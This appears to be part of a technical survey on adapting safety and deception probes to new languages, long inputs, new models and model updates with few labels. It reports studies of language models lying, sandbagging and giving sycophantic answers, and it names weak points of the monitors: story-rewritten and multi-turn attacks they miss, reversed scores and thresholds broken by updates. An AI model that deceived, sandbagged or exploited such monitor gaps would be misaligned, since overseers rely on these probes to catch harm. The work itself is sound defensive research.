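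Training on more languages may not help much. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, a probe trained on English averaged 0.729 in nine other languages, compared with 0.758 for probes trained in each language. Spreading the same number of training examples over ten languages gave 0.741. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a harmfulness probe on 6,000 prompts in each of ten languages. Its mean AUROC on one test fell by 0.006, and its score improved for only one of four model families.

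But some probes depend on the language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained detectors on English, and on one dataset their AUROC fell by 19% in German and 34% in Urdu. Training on all the languages together brought the scores to within three points of those from detectors trained in each language.

Results for less widely used languages also depend on the harmless examples. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) took a harmfulness direction from ten widely used languages and tested it on others, including Swahili and Khmer. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. The scores had shifted, but one or two labelled examples per class were often enough to choose a better threshold.

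In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) compared easy negatives, which are plainly harmless prompts, with hard negatives, which are harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. They fitted probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations. The table gives average AUROCs on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Languages | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
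| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Swahili, Telugu, Amharic | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Poor translation explains at most part of the drop. Telugu and Arabic translations scored about the same on a quality check, but AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic. The two tests also used different harmful prompts, which may have contributed along with the negatives. For the second test, Balani and Panda had trained the probe on hard negatives in English, but its performance still dropped in Amharic. A developer with Amharic traffic therefore needs some hard negatives in Amharic, at least for testing.

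### Long inputs need a better pooling rule first

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set had 3,175 texts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and used validation data to pick the best version and its threshold. When choosing the threshold, they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed.

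The test sets changed the inputs in several ways, including length. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The researchers made long attacks by inserting a short harmful request into similar material.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe, average over tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 6.2% |
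| attention probe | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3.5% |
| linear probe, highest moving average | 2% | 14% | 5% | 8.6% |
| attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 2.6% |
| attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 1.2% | 29% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 2.0% |

The first two probes fail because averaging dilutes a short request. The fourth probe avoids this by computing a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and using the highest average. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the training set gave a similar result but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

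They also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design had a weighted error of 2.5% after training on short prompts. But the search used feedback on some long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that short examples are enough.

Better training might also have improved the linear probes, though it would not have fixed the dilution. Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training procedure for larger probes, and on other datasets their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression.

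Changing the pooling rule can therefore be more useful than labelling long attacks for training. The developer still needs long harmless texts to test for the false alarms that max pooling can cause. One of the designs flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. These texts are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless.

New labels would probably help more with the attacks that the probe still missed under the better pooling rule. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. It also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, perhaps partly because the training set had so few of them. Another option is to send uncertain cases to a language model. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

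### Probes that learn the wording

A probe can also fail on short English prompts if it could separate the classes in its training set without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were above 98% accurate on held-out texts from the same datasets, but detected only 0–43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

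Four checks suggest that the probes relied on wording:

- A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the original datasets.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in the requests and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless questions.
- When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless questions, the probes flagged at most 17%.
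- On safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process, the false-positive rate was 40–80%.

The models themselves classified 96–100% of the texts correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. The training sets were a likely cause of the problem. Their harmful and harmless texts came from collections with different formats, so a probe could score well by recognising the format.

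The third check is inconclusive. The probes also labelled most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, so they may have labelled the rephrased questions harmless only because those were unfamiliar too.

Part of the collapse in accuracy on new collections may also be just a shift in scores. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on several benchmarks and tested them on one they had left out. Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model recognised only 8% and 29% of HarmBench requests. David and Fomin's more varied training set probably accounts for some of the difference.

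Prompted probing, which adds an instruction to classify the input, raised the AUROC on HarmBench to 0.91 without new labels. The average gain across benchmarks was up to about 0.04. Asking the model to choose between classes named A and B worked about as well as naming them malicious and benign, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the definition of the classes. Fitting the prompted probe still requires the old labelled texts.

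If the developer can collect labels, hard negatives are good examples to label because they make wording a less reliable clue. But hard negatives from one source may not be enough. Tsatsos included XSTest's hard negatives in training, but at their default threshold the probes still flagged 29–42% of the hard negatives in another benchmark, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts. Hard negatives should therefore come from the target traffic, where the old probe's false alarms are readily available.

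### Finding and using rare positives

Positive examples are usually harder to find. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 100 texts contains one harmful text on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Labelling texts that the old probe flags finds positives much faster. With 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 30% of flagged texts are harmful. But this method never finds the harmful texts that the probe misses, so some positives need to come from elsewhere, such as user reports or a language model that screens random traffic.

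In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes with very few positives, comparing balanced training sets with ones that included many extra negatives: 1,750 ordinary emails for detecting spam on Gemma-2-9b, and 340 honest answers for detecting dishonesty on Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the positives more weight in the linear probes so that the negatives wouldn't dominate. The 2025 and October 2026 versions of the paper reach the same main conclusions.

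The table from the October 2026 version shows the change from adding negatives, averaged over the five best probes. The last two columns show results for the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Positives | Spam, AUROC | Spam, recall | Dishonesty, AUROC | Dishonesty, recall | Text messages, AUROC | Text messages, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
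| 1–10 | +0.045 | +9 points | +0.055 | +3 points | +0.012 | −3 points |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | +2 points | +0.007 | +4 points | −0.011 | −6 points |

Extra negatives have limited benefit because, in the simplified model described earlier, they can at most halve the error in the mean difference. Five positives with 1,750 negatives are therefore about as good as ten of each, and going from five of each to ten of each helps less once the learning curve flattens.

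The text-message results suggest that adding more emails helps the probe recognize ordinary emails but not ordinary text messages, so the extra negatives should come from the traffic the probe will monitor. A developer can use a random sample of that traffic as negatives without labelling it, because if harmful messages make up 1% of the traffic, only about 1% of the sample would be mislabelled.

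Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails based on one to ten real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives with generated emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10 points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Across all 13 probe types, tripling the positives worked best. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, performance usually fell, perhaps because the probes learned the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

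Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and GPT-4o-mini can write convincing examples of it. Generated examples may help less with a rare kind of misbehaviour that the generator can't depict accurately.

### How many kinds of text to cover

More examples of one kind of text may not help with another. A probe might need many labels because each kind of text is difficult to learn, or because examples of one kind don't cover the others. Checkervarty separated these two reasons. The three concepts had 14 test sets in total, each with its own kind of conversation. For high stakes, these include medical records and tool use, and for following instructions, they include refusing a harmless question and contradicting a document the user supplied.

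Checkervarty trained three probes for each test set, one on conversations of the same kind, one on all kinds, and one on all except that kind. Comparing the first two shows how many mixed examples it takes to replace examples of the right kind. The third probe shows how much the other kinds can teach on their own. The table gives medians for real conversations, including the half-gain sizes introduced earlier:

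| | High stakes | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of kinds | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| half-gain size, same kind | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| half-gain size, mixture | 16 | 20 | 75 |
| gain kept without the same kind | 95% | 76% | 51% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Each kind takes a similar number of examples to learn under all three concepts, so difficulty explains little of the difference. The instruction probe needs a larger mixture mainly because its kinds don't cover one another. By Checkervarty's estimate, coverage accounts for 66% of the log-scale gap in half-gain size for real conversations and 79% for generated ones.

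The learning curves show the average AUROC of probes trained on a mixture of real conversations. The values for budgets of 50 and 200 labels are interpolated from the measured sizes.

| Labelled conversations | High stakes | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 170 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
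| 200 | 0.94 | not measured | 0.94 |

Going from 50 to 200 labels adds about 0.07 for the high-stakes probe and 0.22 for the instruction-following probe. With 50 labels, a developer training a high-stakes probe can use whichever kinds of examples are easiest to collect. An instruction-following probe should cover all six kinds, even though that leaves only about eight examples of each. If n examples of a kind give n/(n + 17) of the possible gain on that kind, eight of each give about a third of the gain on all six kinds, while 17 of each would give half the gain on only three.

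The curves are slightly optimistic for such small budgets because Checkervarty used a separate set of labelled, generated conversations to decide when to stop training, which the numbers in the table don't include. A developer would have to generate a similar set or fix the length of training in advance.

To estimate coverage before labelling real traffic, a developer can generate conversations of each kind, train a probe on one kind and test it on the others. If the average AUROC is T and there are K kinds, Checkervarty estimates that replacing one example of the right kind takes

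R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

mixed examples. If one kind fully covers the others, T is 1 and so is R. If it teaches the probe nothing about them, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For harmful replies, K = 4 and T = 0.75 give R = 2.5, so a half-gain size of 9 becomes about 22 for the mixture, close to the measured 20.

This estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets with real conversations, but for only 8 of 13 with generated ones. Generated conversations made the instruction kinds look more alike than they were, with a T of 0.80 instead of 0.59, so a developer who relies on them may label too few kinds.

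Probes trained on generated conversations also levelled off at a lower AUROC, 0.84 to 0.96, while those trained on real examples of the right kind approached 0.99 to 1.00. Adding more of the same generated text didn't remove the difference. Asking a language model to write the generation prompt from real samples of a given kind of conversation raised the maximum AUROC by up to 0.23, so a few real examples can also improve the generated ones.

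### Dividing 100 labels among four kinds of traffic

Suppose a company fitted a probe on short English chats to detect dangerous requests. Its traffic is now 60% English chats, 20% Indonesian chats, 15% long documents and 5% transcripts of an agent using tools. The company has already changed the pooling rule for long documents and can label 100 examples.

It first sets aside 40 texts for testing, five harmful and five harmless of each kind. As in the earlier calculation, an AUROC estimated from ten texts has a standard error of about 0.11, which is small enough to reveal a kind on which the probe fails badly. The average AUROC over the four kinds has a standard error of about 0.05.

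The other 60 are for training. The company guesses that labels could eventually raise AUROC by 0.02 on English chats, 0.03 on Indonesian chats, 0.08 on long documents and 0.18 on tool use. Call this possible gain h. Assume that the kinds don't cover one another and that each has a half-gain size of 12, so n labels raise its AUROC by

h × n/(n + 12)

One more label then adds about 12h/(n + 12)². The best plan makes this amount equal for every kind, so n + 12 should be proportional to √h. The table compares this plan with three others. The gains are averages over the four kinds, and the last column shows the result if the company's guesses are in the wrong order, with 0.18 for English chats and 0.02 for tool use.

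| Plan | English chats | Indonesian chats | Long documents | Tool use | Gain if the guesses are right | Gain if they are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in proportion to traffic | 36 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| equal | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| best for the guesses | 3 | 6 | 18 | 33 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| compromise | 10 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 0.047 | 0.037 |

Labelling in proportion to traffic puts most of the labels where the probe already works. An equal split gets nearly 90% of the best possible gain without any guesses, so it is a good default. The compromise is reasonable here because evidence supports the guesses. Translation into Indonesian lowered a similar probe's performance by only 0.01. If missed attacks matter more in one kind of traffic, the company can multiply its h by a larger weight before taking the square root.

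With the compromise, the full budget is:

| Kind | Testing | Training, harmful | Training, harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chats | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Indonesian chats | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| long documents | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| tool use | 10 | 12 | 12 | 34 |

These numbers assume a language model has screened the traffic so that annotators see roughly as many harmful texts as harmless ones. If annotators labelled only the old probe's alarms, and 30% of those were harmful, they would need to label about 167 texts to find 50 harmful ones. Labelling only alarms would also make the test too easy, because the old probe would have already caught every harmful text in it.

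The 30 harmless training texts should be hard negatives, since random traffic can supply easy ones without labels. The company could generate one or two variants of each harmful training text, but none from the test texts. It should also limit how many texts come from one customer or template, because low diversity can make even correct labels misleading, as happened when speaker recognition systems were adapted to calls from one phone per person. All of a customer's texts should go either to training or to testing, so that the probe can't score well by recognising the customer.

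The company should keep the 40 test texts out of training permanently, so it can reuse them to check each kind of traffic after the next model update.

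## Adapting deception probes

Deception probes are harder to adapt than harmfulness probes because their labels describe the model's own behaviour. Whether a false reply is a lie depends on what the model that wrote it believes, so a developer who changes models has to collect examples from the new model.

Labelling lies takes more work than labelling prompts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by open models, labels one kind of lie. A reply counts as a lie only if the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Each label therefore requires evidence of what the model believes as well as what it said.

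### When two models disagree about the label

Sycophancy, here meaning switching an answer to match the user's opinion, shows how much this matters. Alpman and Altun used unlabelled anchor texts to move sycophancy probes between four Qwen and Gemma models. They also scored each probe on its original model against the other model's labels. The probe and activations stay the same in this test, so it isolates the effect of the labels. The AUROCs are averages over 12 model pairs.

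| Probe reads | Labels describe | Logistic probe | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| source model | source model | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| source model | target model | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| target model, after the move | target model | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Probes fitted on the target itself also average 0.82 and 0.78, because each model serves as source and target equally often. For the logistic probe, almost two thirds of the loss comes from the labels.

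The models agreed on 78% of all prompts, but on only 70% of those where the user's opinion contradicted both models' usual answers. On these harder prompts, changing the labels lowered the mean-difference probe's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.80. Moving the probe to the other model lowered it almost no further, so a better map between the models would hardly have helped.

The AUROC of 0.80 is surprisingly high given how often the models disagree. If two models switch answers equally often, a perfect yes-or-no detector of one model's switching has an AUROC of (1 + κ)/2 on the other's, where κ is their kappa. On these prompts κ is 0.26, which gives 0.63. The probe probably does better because its graded score also reflects how strongly a prompt pushes any model to agree. That could help a developer find risky prompts, but it doesn't show which ones the target model will give in to. The test covered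 only 32 claims, so the exact split between label and direction losses is uncertain.

Sycophancy can be labelled without annotators. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked a model science questions, then repeated them with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they labelled the reply a sycophantic lie. This method produces positive examples only when the model switches, which may be rare. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, found that a Qwen model gave in to social pressure on only 1 of 27 facts that it knew. At that rate, collecting 16 positive examples would take about 430 questions.

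### Apollo Research's instruction pairs

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a deception probe without waiting for a model to lie. They paired each factual statement with two system prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be dishonest. They inserted the statement as the model's reply and fitted logistic regression to the activations to predict which prompt had been used. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, which kept the probe from relying on whether the finished statement was true.

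Since the training labels come from the prompts, a developer can repeat this training on any model without labelling its behaviour, but still needs labelled behaviour to test the probe. On Llama-3.3-70B, Apollo's probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) had less success applying the recipe to Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets of the model's own replies. It was 0.984 on a game in which the system prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right.

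One example suggests why the score can fall below 0.5. The model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. They also found that the probe flagged harmless fiction.

### Is there one deception direction?

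Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and token choices. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while no other factor explained more than 3%. They then compared general instructions with pairs written for particular types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Probe | AUROC on the ten datasets |
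|---|---|
| Apollo's default instructions | 0.689 on average |
| one instruction pair chosen for all datasets | 0.721 on average |
| best deception-type pair for each dataset | 0.797 on average |
| fitted on labelled replies from each dataset | at least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The matched pairs gain 0.108 over the default, compared with 0.032 for the single pair. However, Natarajan and colleagues chose the matched pairs by their test results, so 0.797 is biased upward. The best pair on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On generated examples of 16 deception types, the matching probe beat the default for 12 but ranked among the best three for only eight. Several types were easy for many probes, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect an intention to deceive that is common to different types.

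The small gain from the single instruction pair also doesn't rule out a general deception direction, because Natarajan and colleagues didn't fit one probe on examples of every kind of deception. They chose the pair from existing ones, using 150 labelled replies from three datasets.

Ying and colleagues fitted probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted on any one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe fitted on all five kinds plus sycophantic lies did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So a direction that works broadly can exist even if training on one kind of lie doesn't find it.

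They explain the failures with a measure of similarity between two probes, w_A and w_B:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. For example, weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 9 and 1, the scores have a correlation of 0.8. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, a developer can't use it to avoid labelling, because the second probe requires labelled target data.

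In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that adding a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to their training data did not give the best AUROC on any of four tests. This seems to contradict the result on joint training, but the mixture didn't include the kinds of lies in those tests, whereas Ying and colleagues' joint training set did. The two results are compatible if variety helps mainly when it covers the kinds of lies that the probe will be used to detect.

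The tests with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B also show how much the results depend on the kind of lie and the layer. The first two result columns are for logistic probes trained on other lies. The last column gives the range across the two layers for a probe trained on half of the test dataset.

| Lie in the test | Layer 20% of the way through | Layer 66% of the way through | Trained on the same dataset |
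|---|---|---|---|
| false claim about itself, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the last probe reads the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the reply was deceptive. Still, the large gap in the bottom row suggests that the model contains the necessary information but that the transferred probe uses the wrong direction.

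### Finding the part that transfers

If a probe mixes general and specific directions, a developer might be able to keep only the general ones. Yoo and Skapars tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained on roleplaying replies and split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them.

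The researchers first used labelled target replies to choose components, but still fitted the probe's weights on the roleplaying data. With only 8 to 15 of the first 100 components, this probe performed nearly as well as one fitted on the target data.

Yoo and Skapars then tried choosing components without any target data. A language model read the training examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast and rated how well it should apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in both runs.

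| Probe | AUROC on insider-trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| roleplaying data, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| roleplaying data, components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| roleplaying data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| fitted on target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choice of components closed 78% of the gap to the label-based choice on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Using the language model would be more useful in practice, because the label-based choice used four fifths of each target dataset, and with that many labels, fitting a target probe is simpler and works better. Both methods need testing beyond one model and one source dataset.

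The components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't transfer better than the full probe, so a developer can't find the part of a deception probe that generalizes just by keeping its largest weights.

### Perfect transfer between topics

Nyoma reports that probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on lies about one topic (geography, science or history) all had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. This looks like strong evidence for a general direction, though each topic had only 12 facts.

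But every lie came after the same instructions for a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A rule that only checked whether the prompt mentioned a game would also score 1.000. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned this difference between the prompts. Testing on another topic can't rule that out, since the template stays the same.

Nyoma later trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. AUROC averaged 0.873 when the models came from the same family and 0.821 when they came from different families. The wording of one template therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance. But the model is told to mislead someone in both games, so the probes could still be detecting the instruction instead of the lie.

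The probes might also have used prompt length to detect lies. When Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones, probes moved between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90. But a probe moved from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, ranking almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma leaves open whether the length or the filler itself caused the reversal.

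### Lies without an instruction

A stricter test uses prompts that don't tell the model to lie and labels each reply by whether it is deceptive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive and used a second language model to judge whether each reply was honest. Luikham compared these spontaneous lies with instructed ones.

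| Probe trained on | AUROC on instructed lies | AUROC on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Instructed and spontaneous lies clearly share some signal. Their probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 by chance. But probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better, perhaps because the prompts contained no instruction to lie that the probe could learn to recognise. Luikham suggests two other explanations. Spontaneous deception may be subtler, and its noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on details of the scenarios.

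The transfer was much weaker for telling types of lies apart. A classifier trained on instructed replies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The probe also has to run on the reply. At the last token of the prompt, even a probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of only 0.604, too low to give the developer a reliable warning before the model answered.

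For a developer with few labels, spontaneous lies seem better to collect if the model tells enough of them, but they are harder to label. On 120 replies, the judge's yes-or-no ratings agreed with a human's 82–85% of the time. If the judge mislabelled 16% of each class, the developer would need roughly twice as many replies to estimate the direction as well as with correct labels.

### When the scores come out reversed

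A deception probe can give most lies lower deception scores than honest replies. One independent test ran Apollo's published replies through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on roleplaying had an AUROC of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging. Multiplying their scores by −1 raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84.

The cause is uncertain. The roleplaying replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 even in the smallest model, which suggests that something simpler than deception may separate the classes. The larger Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the replies, so the labels described its behaviour rather than that of the probed models.

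The layer may matter too. Yoo and Skapars used the same source and target datasets as the independent test on Llama-3.1-8B. They got 0.606 from a layer about halfway through the model, while the independent test got 0.157 from a layer 27.5% of the way through. Differences in fitting procedure may also have contributed, but Moustafa and colleagues saw a similar change, from 0.64 to 0.31 on hazardous questions, when they switched layers. A developer who changes the layer should therefore check the sign again.

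Some reversals follow from how researchers define a lie. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, then counted true statements as lies because they violate the user's expectation. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, roughly as expected for a truth probe with its labels switched. Before changing the probe's sign, a developer should check that both datasets use "deceptive" in the same sense.

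### What it costs to find the sign

Finding the right sign takes only a few labels if the probe separates the classes well. Suppose that, with the correct sign, a random lie scores above a random honest reply with probability 0.8. The developer labels five lies and five honest replies, pairs them at random, and chooses the sign that orders most pairs correctly. The chance of choosing correctly is the probability that at least three of the five pairs have the right order:

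10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

With seven pairs, it is 0.97. The table shows how the result depends on the probe.

| AUROC with the correct sign | Five pairs (10 labels) | Seven pairs (14 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 68% | 71% |
| 0.73 | 87% | 91% |
| 0.80 | 94% | 97% |
| 0.84 | 97% | 98% |

Comparing the average score of all the lies with the average score of all the honest replies makes better use of the labels. If both sets of scores are Gaussian with the same spread, ten labels then give the right sign 97% of the time, instead of 94%, for an AUROC of 0.80.

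The five lies should come from different templates, because lies from one template might all share the feature that reversed the scores.

The choice of sign is much less reliable when the probe is weak. At an AUROC of 0.60, it takes about 65 pairs to choose the sign correctly 95% of the time. The procedure returns a sign even if the probe carries no signal. In that case, all five pairs will still agree about 6% of the time by chance, so agreement in a small sample doesn't prove that the probe works.

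Flipping a reversed probe may not be worthwhile. In the independent test, flipped probes scored at most 0.84, while probes fitted on sandbagging scored at least 0.99. When the classes are that far apart, a mean-difference probe fitted on the same ten labels could plausibly do as well as the flipped one. The sign check is most useful as a warning that the old probe has learned something other than the intended concept.

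Flipping also fails when the traffic contains several kinds of deception. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.9 on roleplaying lies and 0.2 on sandbagging. Flipping its scores changes these to 0.1 and 0.8, so the probe ranks one kind backwards either way. The developer would have to identify the kind of traffic first and use a separate probe for each, or fit one probe on labelled examples of both.

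### What a few labels can't fix

Probes trained on one kind of lie don't reliably detect others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural-network probes on instructed lies from four open models. Probes using one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 labelled transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Probes using all the tested layers and the most data averaged 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data.

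As more instructed lies were added, AUROC on the unseen kinds of deception held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then fell slightly, although some models were exceptions. On wrong answers to hazardous questions, probes for Llama and Mistral ended near chance, at 0.49 and 0.47. The loss was smallest for Llama on the game about false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. A developer who has 100 labelled instructed lies would therefore probably gain more from labelling another kind of deception than from collecting thousands more instructed lies.

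Sometimes the activations a probe reads contain too little signal. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe for Gemma-2-27B on half of the hazardous-question dataset and tested it on the other half, but its AUROC was only 0.61. A few more labels are unlikely to help much then, and trying another layer or a different kind of monitor is more promising.

Labels can also be systematically wrong about what a model believes. The usual procedure compares a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a plain question. If the model knows the truth but gives the same false answer both times, the developer will label the lie an honest mistake. Collecting more labels this way would repeat the error, so the developer needs separate evidence of what the model knows, such as its performance on a task that requires knowing the fact.

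## Setting the alarm threshold on little data

A probe that ranks texts well can still raise far too many or far too few alarms, because a model update can move its scores across the old threshold. Developers can correct the threshold using only harmless texts, which most of them have plenty of. But the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 1% of those texts, which is only about ten in a collection of 1,000.

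### Updates that keep the ranking and break the threshold

Shire and Kim measured this on 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then switched to the updated model without changing the probe or the threshold. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests. In each test, they randomly split the harmless prompts into two parts 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to measure the false-positive rate.

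The rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. By Duan's AUROC criteria, a drop of 0.05 or a value below 0.70, none of the 18 probes needed repair. These are six of the tests:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
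| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference tuning | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first test, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17 averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages.) Suppose a company screens 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful. Before the update, the probe raises about 1,000 false alarms and 396 correct ones. Afterwards, it raises about 15,000 false alarms and 791 correct ones. The probe catches twice as many harmful prompts, but reviewers have 11 times as many alarms to read, and only 5% of them are correct,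 down from 28%.

In the last test, false alarms fell instead, and recall fell by half. This failure is easier to miss because reviewers rarely complain about fewer false alarms.

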